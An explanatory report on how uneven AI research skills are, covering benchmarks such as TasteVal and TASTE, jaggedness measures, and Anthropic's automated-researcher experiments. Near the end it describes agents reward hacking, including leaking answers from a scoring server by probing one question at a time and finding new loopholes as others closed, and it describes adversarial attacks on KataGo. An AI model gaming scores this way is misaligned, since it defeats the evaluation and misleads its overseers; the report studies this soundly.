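*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) lists three parts of research judgment: picking problems worth solving, designing experiments, and interpreting the results. It tests the second and third. A model receives one of eight problems from AI development, such as choosing training data or predicting human preferences, and decides which experiments to run. A separate agent, the same for every participant, writes the code, runs each experiment and reports back, so weak programming skills don't lower a participant's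 score. Each run may use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip widely used in AI, and must finish within 120 hours.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience related to the tasks, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task under the same limits, after several paid hours of reading about the field. The best attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

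The main score is a ratio of computing times. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain result and a model needs 20, the model scores 2. Computing time is a natural unit because it is scarce and experiments use it up. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste*, a forum post about another test, similarly argues that a researcher who picks the right experiments gets more out of the same chips. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 each, about a thirtieth of the $9,123 for the experts, mostly because people's time is expensive.

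So Opus 5.5 is probably better than the best of about three experts at this kind of work. That doesn't show it is better than the best people in the world, which "superhuman" would require. The 2.3 figure doesn't mean that its results were 2.3 times as good. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the final results without regard to computing time. By that measure, quality has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up, while efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025.

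The tasks also suit AI because each comes with a quick and reliable score, which real research seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts also did not try the tasks without a score, so their efficiency might have fallen as much.

Jaffe and Sherburn conclude from the records of the runs that models are worse than the experts at telling whether a result is meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, a slightly older model, rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas, and found that none of the models' 540 final submissions contained a component that was new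 to the literature. No human submission did either: 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts, and 8% modified a part. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time to invent a new component.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to the first part of research judgment, deciding what deserves work. It asked a model which of two AI safety research proposals was better. An AI model had written the proposals in answer to questions mostly derived from real proposals by people in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Experienced safety researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points.

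The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where random guessing would give 50%. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Baig and colleagues estimated human agreement at 77%, using scores from researchers who had not been part of the same discussion. On the 50 pairs where one such researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

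Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 pairs are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it, which could explain the low score. Such a tendency might be easy to correct.

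A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that the researchers behind the human score could discuss and change their judgments, while the models could not. Before the discussions, agreement among the researchers was 53%, hardly better than chance. The reply conceded both facts but argued that extra reasoning effort is the fairer equivalent for a model. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum. The objection seems right, though limited in scope. The test compares a model's first opinion with the considered opinion of people who had argued about it, and only on pairs where someone ended up sure.

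The two tests can give such different results because they define success differently. TasteVal measures whether an experiment improves the score, so a model can do far better than any expert. TASTE compares a model's answers with researchers' judgments, so a model would lose a mark whenever it was right and they were wrong. The test can therefore show that a model falls short of people but not that it surpasses them. The participants also do different work. In TasteVal they learn from dozens of hours of experiments on a fixed problem, while in TASTE they have to predict the value of a project that nobody has started.

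The 60% figure also dates from August. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, in September, and Fable 5.2, in November, and models have improved on TasteVal so quickly that either might score differently.

### How much steering do developers still do?

The work that AI companies delegate to their systems is also evidence of what those systems can do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research AI carries out. By the company's estimate, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them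 into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy rated the level of automation. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, and none of it was done without people.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The remaining 12% can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%, because Google DeepMind counted code changes while Anthropic counted kinds of research work, and work that Claude "led" still had a human supervisor.

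Who steers the work is also indirect evidence of the AI's skill. A company may keep people involved because the AI has poor judgment, because a mistake would be serious, or because it hasn't yet updated its procedures. All three factors probably contributed to the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. Still, both companies have handed over coding much faster than they have handed over directing the work, as one would expect if the AI's judgment lags behind its coding.

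### Turning a profile into a number

| Skill | Best or typical AI result | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of writing code | 535,000 lines translated in 11 days | Cannot type as fast | Sumner |
| Complex inference coding | 75% of tasks failed | Not measured | Udinmwen |
| Well-defined calculation | 49 of 50 problems | About a day or less per problem for a world expert | Chandra and colleagues |
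| Breadth of recall | 46 of 50 without web search | Could attempt only a fraction, in physicists' judgment | Chandra and colleagues |
| Easy questions, one try | 97.8% | 90.8%, on a quarter of the questions | Kelly and colleagues |
| Easy questions, 16 correct of 16 | 92.4% | Not measured | Kelly and colleagues |
| Admitting ignorance | Guessed on 4% to 59% of the questions missed | Not measured | Artificial Analysis |
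| Designing and interpreting experiments | 2.3 times the best expert's efficiency | 1, by definition | Jaffe and Sherburn |
| Choosing between research proposals | 60% agreement | 77% agreement | Baig and colleagues |

The rows have no common unit, so one can't average them or say how uneven the profile is overall. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way round this. For each task i, they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the standard deviation σ of human scores:

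zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

The result is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person, or the average expert if the comparison group consists of experts. To stop a few enormous values from swamping the rest, they cut z off at a limit C, for example at +3 and −3. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the N values that remain, where z̄ is their average:

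J = √( ((z₁ − z̄)² + (z₂ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) / N )

A model that is equally good or equally bad at everything has an index of 0. Morris and colleagues give an example with two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, answered 13.2 of 15 questions on a mathematics competition where people average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so its z-score is 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, for a z-score of −1.02. Together these give an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, which give an index of 0.91. By this measure the newer model is less uneven, because it improved more on the puzzles than on the mathematics.

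For a research assistant, this fall in the index could be misleading. The competition has only 15 questions, so the highest possible z is 2.50, and the mathematics score had almost no room left to rise. The cut-off at 3 has the same effect. Suppose a system has z values of 2 for recall and −1 for judgment, which gives an index of 1.5, and a later version reaches 10 for recall and 2 for judgment. With the cut-off, the index drops to 0.5, although the real distance between the two skills has grown from 3 to 8. The index can therefore fall while the surplus grows, and the argument about uneven skills concerns the surplus. Measuring it would require reporting the values before the cut-off, on tests without a maximum score.

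The ten-domain score published by Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025 has an even lower ceiling. Because it is capped, even a score of 100% would not show the size of any surplus. The score is better at exposing weaknesses. GPT-4 scored 27% overall, and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory, a weakness that is easy to miss in use because GPT-5 could keep long documents in view. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that strengths can mask weaknesses like this. A system that can hold a lot of text at once seems to remember, as long as somebody supplies the text again each time. A system that searches the web seems to have reliable recall, because it checks facts it would otherwise get wrong. They called such workarounds "capability contortions" and advised against mistaking them for the missing ability.

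The same caution applies to the table, because an assistant that has a fixed problem and gets its attempts scored quickly can try so many experiments that it looks like a researcher with excellent judgment.

### Which skill is the weakest?

The skill most likely to lag is choosing which problems deserve work, especially when it takes months to find out whether the choice was good. It is the only research skill in the table on which the best model tested did clearly worse than people in a direct comparison. TasteVal doesn't measure it, and Jaffe and Sherburn say that their forecasts would be too fast if it improves more slowly than the skills they measured. In physics, Chandra and colleagues have a similar impression. They find that agents asked for new problems dwell on details that a person would find uninteresting, and that agents are poor at giving up on a problem that is too hard and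 finding an easier one that is equally interesting. The physicists say that they can't put numbers on this and that other researchers may have had different experiences. The striking successes also fit the pattern, because people had already picked out the famous open problems in mathematics, and people chose the problem on which Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did so well.

Another candidate is telling a real result from noise, and an assistant that can't do this will also choose badly what to try next. Complex engineering could be another, if professionals turn out to succeed much more than 25% of the time on the tasks that OpenAI's agents failed. AI systems score lower on visual perception than on either of these in some tests, but much research doesn't require it.

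Choosing problems is therefore the single skill most likely to lag furthest behind, but the evidence is thin. It consists of one test with 92 pairs of proposals, run on a model that Anthropic has since surpassed, and the impressions of experts. Nobody can say precisely how far behind the skill is. A test with about 370 pairs would halve the margin of error. A better test would be to fund both proposals in each pair and see which one taught the researchers more, but the tested models would be several generations out of date by the time the results came in.

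## What causes the unevenness, and will it last?

Researchers have proposed four main causes for the uneven skills of current AI systems. More training would weaken some of these causes and strengthen others, so how long the unevenness lasts depends on which matter most.

### Practice needs a score

A language model first learns by predicting text, and developers then train it further. In 2025, a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards became a major stage of this further training, according to Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and the training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers. Models trained this way learn to break a problem into intermediate steps without anyone showing them how.

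Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, gives three conditions for this kind of practice: the model can start afresh after each attempt, it can make a great many attempts, and an automatic process can score each one. Coding and mathematics often meet all three, but choosing a research problem meets none. If a program can test code in one minute, one machine can score 1,440 attempts a day. If it takes six months to learn whether a research question was worth asking, a team gets two results a year, and somebody still has to judge whether the answers mattered. Skills that can't be practised this way have to come from imitating people or from what the model learns on other tasks, and Karpathy expects them to lag.

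The timing of recent progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, and attributes it to reasoning models, which developers train largely in this way. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress.)

More training of this kind would probably make the profile more uneven, because the extra practice goes to skills that are already scored. Morris and colleagues suspect the same, and think that more varied text in the first stage of training might make the profile more even, but they tested neither idea. The gap could still close if practice on scored tasks also improves unscored ones, or if developers find an easy way to score judgment. For example, they could ask a model which of two old research projects turned out better, but the results are probably in the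 model's training data.

### What text leaves out

Text records what people wrote but little of the thinking that produced it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) uses its title as a term for abilities that shape human behaviour but are hard to infer from it. Its list includes four that a research assistant needs: monitoring one's own work, dropping a strategy that isn't working, learning throughout life, and leaping from observations to a new explanation.

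As an illustration, Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces, but none produced a working page reliably, usually because the chess positions were invalid. In separate sessions, the researchers gave repeated feedback to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but it kept using the approach that had failed, even though it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions. The researchers expect later models to fix this particular fault.

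Mineault and colleagues' broader evidence comes from long tasks. If a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task. The tasks it completes half the time would then be about three times as long as those it completes 80% of the time. For models since GPT-4, they are about five times as long, so these models do recover from some mistakes. For people, they are about 25 times as long. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the length of task that models complete half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but this ratio hardly changed. The researchers conclude that models now make fewer mistakes per step but have become little better at recovering from them.

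A model can have a worse ratio than people and still do better at every task length anyone has tested, because the ratio measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Mythos completes half of 16-hour tasks, while people completed only about 20% in the earlier set of attempts that the human curve comes from.

Training on more text of the same kind probably would not supply the missing abilities if they leave so little trace in it. Mineault and colleagues think training after the first stage already restores some of them, and they propose adding new kinds of data, such as recordings of people thinking aloud, eye movements and brain activity. They concede that ordinary AI research may solve the problem before such data can help. They also understate what text contains. Laboratory notebooks, referee reports and long forum arguments contain many examples of people changing their minds,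 although researchers rarely publish the projects they abandon.

### Speed and copying

Some of AI's strengths come from being software. A developer can copy a trained model like any other file, so thousands of copies can have the same skill, and each can work faster than a person. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the study of consultants, describes in his One Useful Thing essay *The Shape of AI* how researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are painstaking summaries of the medical evidence on a question. This took two days instead of roughly 12 years of human work. With 250 working days in a year, that is about 1,500 times as fast.

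This advantage helps most with recall, reading, and writing code, because a computer can also store large amounts of text exactly and search it quickly. It helps little with work that requires waiting. The system in Mollick's example could not email researchers to ask for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle the cases that needed that data.

More training won't remove this cause, and better chips will increase it.

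### Models forget what they did yesterday

A human researcher learns from every project, but a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, normally stay fixed after release. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes two ways around this. A developer can update the weights with new experience, or let the model keep notes and files to reread later. Updating the weights can damage what the model already knows. Research in 1989 showed that training a neural network on new material could overwrite what it had learned before, a problem now called catastrophic forgetting.

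Current agents mostly rely on notes and files, and these have so far helped only modestly. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much models gain from experience:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

In one of the tasks, a model answers 40 questions about a database with obscure names for its tables and columns. A model that remembers what the names mean needs fewer queries for each later question. Halfway through, the names change, so the model must also notice that some of what it learned is out of date. Over six such tasks, the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in view, captured 25% of the available gain. It captured 18% when it had to keep its own notes instead. Models often kept relying on an early assumption after feedback had shown it was wrong.

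*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng et al., 2026) reports a similar comparison on machine learning research. Five agents worked through series of related tasks, usually with 30 minutes for each, either keeping their earlier work or starting from nothing every time. A quarter of the way through the time, agents that kept their earlier work led by 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with experience than without it. Experience helped the agents find a good solution sooner, but it seldom improved their final result. The tasks may have been too short to show a larger benefit, since half an hour was enough for an agent without experience to catch up.

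The results of *Continual Learning Exam* look worse than they are. The exam has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. An agent that learned nothing but had a 75% chance of passing any level it reached would do about as well. It would pass about 46% of the levels and finish about 24% of the tasks, because an agent that fails a level can't attempt the later ones. The exam's main scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the best system learns.

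The lack of lasting learning mainly limits the AI's judgment, which human researchers develop partly by seeing their own projects fail. Longer training before release doesn't fix this, because the learning still stops at release, but a new method might. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", though he has a stake in the claim because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. If he is right, this weakness could quickly become a strength, because a developer could combine what thousands of copies had learned on different projects, giving the AI more experience than any human researcher has.

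### The case that unevenness lasts

In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner argues that AI may keep getting better while remaining bad at important things. She gives three reasons besides the difficulty of checking some kinds of work.

A model can use only the context that someone can give it. A code base is ideal because it is all text. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages research grants, which involves using several awkward university websites, following guidance that is partly out of date, and knowing whom to ask for an exception. In some settings, such as military use, opponents also try to make the AI fail. Other work is physical or depends on physical experience. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment by hand and then works out why they don't quite fit. Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI without hands-on experience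 advising as well as a scientist with decades in the laboratory.

These three reasons apply much less to a research assistant that studies AI than to AI in general. Its experiments run on computers, and most of its context is code and text. Toner herself says that a scientific team using AI is a fully cooperative setting. Some context will still be missing, such as why a laboratory gave up on an idea two years ago, if nobody recorded the reason. But the difficulty of checking work applies in full, so it is the main reason to expect lasting unevenness in AI research.

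Toner also thinks AI may eventually be better than people at most or all things. Lasting unevenness changes the order in which skills arrive and the time between them, and the surplus depends on both.

Mollick thinks that AI could become extremely capable and still never quite cover human work, with its lack of lasting memory as the main example. This contradicts a popular picture in which AI's abilities expand to cover everything people can do, so that its relative weaknesses no longer matter. Even a small weakness can become a bottleneck that stops people from automating a whole task. Some of Mollick's bottlenecks have nothing to do with skill and would slow down a perfectly even AI just as much. A clinical trial, for example, takes years because patients have to take the drug and doctors have to watch what happens.

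Weaknesses can also last because nobody measures them. Mineault and colleagues collected the 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported when they released three models in late 2025. They sorted the tests into three tiers by the most demanding mental ability each required. The top tier contains abilities that AI researchers have rarely explored, such as self-reflection, flexibility and lifelong learning. Almost all of the tests fell in the middle tier, which includes planning and logical reasoning, or below. The two clear exceptions were a test of puzzles with unfamiliar rules and a test of customer service.

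The AI model GPT-5.2 did the sorting, and companies may have tests that they don't report. A skill that nobody tests isn't necessarily weak. But if a skill is weak and no test reveals it, a developer has little reason to work on it and no way to tell whether the work succeeded.

### The case that it shrinks

Developers aim their effort at whatever holds their systems back. Mollick calls such a weakness a "reverse salient", the term the historian Thomas Hughes used in his study of electrical systems for the one problem that held up the rest. Language models were obviously weak at mathematics until developers concentrated on it, and then they improved rapidly. Poor image generation limited AI-made slides and diagrams until Google released a much better image model in 2025. On this view, a serious weakness attracts the money and talent that will remove it, often suddenly.

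The history of such weaknesses is also a reason not to call any of them permanent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of AI systems that do research, notes that abilities missing from one generation of models have appeared in the next, and recommends retesting every negative finding on each new model.

More generally, models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two on coding, and still 0.68 for tests of different kinds.

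A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of all the test scores that captures the most variance between models. If this sum captures most of the variance, a single number summarizes each model well. It captured about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and 90% in Krakauer's (2026) *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which used five well-known tests. Psychologists have done similar work on people for over a century, and Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the general factor's share in human intelligence at 40% to 50%.

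| Who took the tests | Tests | Share of variance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 models | 5 | 90% | Krakauer |
| 8 models, March 2023 to March 2024 | 4 | 92% | Krakauer |
| 4 models, from September 2024 | 4 | 64% | Krakauer |
| 591 models | 12 | about 66% | Ilić and Gignac, as Krakauer reports |
| Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks since 2023 | about 50% | Epoch AI |
| People | Many | 40% to 50% | Ilić and Gignac |

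The common factor seems at least as strong in models as in people, but the comparison exaggerates its strength in models. Krakauer's 19 models range from Llama 2, a weak model from 2023, to the far stronger o1-preview from 2024. Later models are better at nearly everything, so any two tests will rank them in mostly the same order. A sample of people ranging from toddlers to professors would also show a very strong common factor. Besides, models learn from much the same text, and companies train them with the well-known tests in mind.

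The fall from 92% to 64% coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Krakauer suggests that a second factor then appeared, separating models that search deeply for a solution from those that recall widely. This would fit the idea that practice on checkable problems improves some skills but not others. However, the result rests on only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways, so the largest component would capture at least a third of the variance whatever the scores were. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

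Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. One deep ability may underlie all the skills, so that a developer who raises it improves them all. Or the skills may be separate, and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers invest in each. A small second component slightly supports the idea that the skills are separate. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weaker at vision and the hardest mathematics, and the five highest are all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

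### Why a common factor can't show that one model is even

The statistics compare models with one another, while jaggedness compares a model with people. Suppose a single general ability, G, explains every score perfectly:

score at skill i = aᵢ + bᵢ × G

Here, a is the skill's starting level and b is how fast it rises with G. Before looking for a common factor, researchers usually put all the tests on the same scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its spread. This removes a and the size of b. The calculation doesn't use the human level at each skill.

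Three invented models show the consequence, with 100 as the level of a competent professional.

| Model | Recall | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 20 |
| B | 250 | 40 |
| C | 350 | 60 |

The correlation between the two skills is exactly 1, so one factor explains all of the variance. Yet every model is well above the professional at recall and well below at judgment, and the gap between the two scores grows from 130 points to 290. If later models keep improving in equal steps, judgment would reach 100 in model E, whose recall would be 550.

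So a strong common factor is good evidence that the weakest skill will keep improving, which makes a complete research assistant more likely, but it isn't evidence that the assistant's other skills will be close to human level when it is built. People also don't fit the models' pattern well, since their strong and weak subjects in *Humanity's First Exam* were the reverse of the models'.

Developers' attention to weak skills is better evidence for a shrinking gap, because it could make those skills improve faster than the strong ones. But developers need to measure a weakness before they can correct it through training. A program could check answers in mathematics, but it can't check whether a model has chosen a good research problem. Meanwhile, developers have a strong reason to keep improving coding, because they sell it.

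### An observation that would separate the two views

Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks that were not in their training and checking whether the scores follow the common factor. They should if one deep ability drives performance on everything, but they might not if developers have to pay to develop each skill separately. The test is hard to run because nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on.

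For a research assistant, the most informative version of this test would use a skill that has no automatic score, such as predicting which research projects will prove worthwhile. Researchers would keep the questions secret, have professionals answer them too, and repeat the test on each new generation of models. If scores stayed flat until a developer built special training for the skill, that would be evidence that the unevenness will last, at least while some research skills have no such training.

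Rising scores alone would not settle the matter, as models A to C show. The weak skill also has to gain on the strong ones. Where both skills have a natural scale, one can measure the distance between them in doublings:

distance = log₂(strong skill ÷ human level) − log₂(weak skill ÷ human level)

A model with 8 times human recall and a quarter of human skill at experiment design is 3 doublings above human level in recall and 2 below in design, a distance of 5 doublings. If its successor has 16 times human recall and half of human skill at design, both skills have improved but the distance is still 5. If design had reached human level instead, the distance would be 4, all of it from the surplus in recall. A distance that kept falling over several generations would support the view that unevenness shrinks. For judgment, researchers would have to compare crossing dates instead.

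Nobody has yet published such a series for research skills. An easy way to start one would be to repeat the test on pairs of research proposals with each new model.

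## Can strong skills make up for a weak one in research?

Strong skills can make up for a weak one when there is more than one way to do a job. A researcher with poor judgment but a thousand tireless assistants could test every idea instead of picking the best one. If an AI system can work like this, it could become a useful researcher before its weakest skill reaches human level. The argument about uneven skills would then start from too strong a premise, namely that an assistant must be at least human-level at every research-relevant skill.

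### Search in place of intuition

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining about 200 million positions a second. A grandmaster examines very few and relies on intuition from years of play to choose which moves to consider. Deep Blue judged each position more crudely, but it looked so far ahead that it still won.

A program whose strengths make up for a weak skill can still lose to an opponent that targets that skill, as has happened in Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone could download. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before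 the capture. The attacker won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo much stronger than any person, but it plays so badly otherwise that human amateurs beat it.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, learned it from the attacker's games. Pelrine was one level below the top amateur ranking, according to Vice, and then won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play, Engadget reports. Pelrine even won after giving a KataGo bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

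Search, KataGo's great strength, did little to make up for this flaw. When KataGo searched about 2,400 times as much before each move, the attacker's win rate fell only from 97% to 72%. Training didn't remove the flaw either, even though a person can explain to a novice how to defend against the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a KataGo that had practised on examples of the attack and never lost to the original attacker. They then trained the attacker further, using 8% as much computing power as the defensive training had taken, and it won 92% of the time. Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence training also failed to remove the flaw, as did a different type of neural network.

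A system can be far better than people at a task overall and still lack a skill that people would consider part of it. KataGo's flaw hardly mattered in ordinary games, and players used the program for years without finding it. A similar flaw in a research assistant might also go unnoticed for a long time, because most experiments don't involve an opponent looking for weaknesses.

### Amdahl's law

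The opposing view is that research is a chain of tasks, and the slowest one sets the pace. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl first applied to programs running on several processors, puts numbers on this. If AI does a share p of the work k times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual speed, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If AI takes over 90 hours of a 100-hour project and works ten times as fast as people, its part takes 9 hours. People still need 10 hours for theirs, so the project takes 19 hours in total, which is 5.3 times as fast. If the AI's part took no time, the 10 human hours would remain, which gives the tenfold ceiling mentioned earlier.

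| Share of the work automated | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI does 50% or 90% of the research work, and does it 100 times as fast as people, making it even faster would barely speed up the research overall. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% would help far more.

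But the speed-up should be taken seriously even before AI has every skill that research requires. By Amdahl's law, a laboratory that automates 90% of its work could get almost ten times as much done while people still supply all of the judgment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises a risk report by Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it.

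The law also assumes that the human part stays the same size. Suppose the 10 human hours go into choosing which ideas to test. If AI can easily test every candidate, people may need only 2 hours to list them, which would raise the maximum speedup from tenfold to fiftyfold. The human part can also grow if the AI produces more results than anyone has time to read. Two experiments at Anthropic provide direct evidence on which of these happens.

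### Nine copies of Claude on one problem

In the weak-supervision experiment mentioned earlier, from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. A small model judges which of two chat answers is better, and makes many mistakes. A larger model learns from those judgments, and the aim is for it to end up better than its teacher. The small model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

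gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best student − teacher)

Each term is a test score, and the "best student" is the same larger model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the best student 80% and the actual student 75%, the method has recovered three quarters of the gap.

The two researchers who recovered 23% spent seven days tuning four published methods. The agents chose their own methods. Each had a separate workspace, shared its findings and code with the others, and could send predictions to a server that returned a score. They worked a combined 800 hours to recover 97%, at about $22 an hour.

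That comparison makes the agents look better than they should. Two people working normal days for a week put in roughly 110 hours, and they adjusted old methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could also ask for a score as often as they liked, so their final method scored well partly because it happened to suit this test.

Results on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic applied the agents' two best methods from chat to mathematics and code. The best one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in code, where the best human-tuned method recovered half as much. The second recovered 75% in mathematics but made the model worse at code, because it relied on the larger model's untrained guesses, which were poor for code.

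The agents' work did not help at production scale. When the researchers tried one of the ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by half a point, which could be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues list its score as 78%, so the method that scored 97% may not have been tested at that scale. The researchers suspect they used the idea badly, since they tried only a very simple way of extracting the large model's opinions. They also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data at hand.

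Some of the agents used reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to pick it, ignoring the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random starting numbers, kept the one that scored best by luck, and built the next generation from it. In the most ingenious trick, an agent extracted the answers to the five questions it was least sure of from the scoring server, by changing its prediction for one question at a time and checking whether the score went up or down.

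The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found another. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

A second, broader experiment followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and falling for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Each test measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these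 shares over three to five tests, so a method that brought no improvement on just one test scored zero.

Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, wrote up a new training method, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code beforehand and blocked methods that used test data or copied a stronger model. The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for the target model's own reward hacking.

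For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each method. Chen and colleagues then ran the methods, so the researchers never saw results and could not revise their proposals.

| Failure | Human ideas | Hours until the agents beat the best one | Gap closed by the agents' best method |
|---|---|---|---|
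| Jailbreaks | 7 | 14.5 | 67% |
| Deception | 6 | 9.7 | 82% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 7.4 | 26% |
| Social bias | 4 | 6.7 | 60% |
| Power seeking | 1 | 3.5 | 41% |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 2.8 | 79% |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0.0 | 96% |

The average was 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long at about $4 an hour each costs around $130, not counting the chips, while a researcher paid $150 an hour could cost $1,200 for a single idea. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Without those three, the average rises to 8.6 hours.

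Chen and colleagues rightly say that this isn't a direct comparison. Under a scoring rule that gives zero for one failed test, someone who can't see the results can't find and fix the failure. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were all equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of five points, the highest score would still be about 13 points too high. Anthropic's summary makes the gap look larger by comparing the agents' best methods for deception, which averaged 85% over several runs, with the average human idea, at 20%. According to the same summary, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

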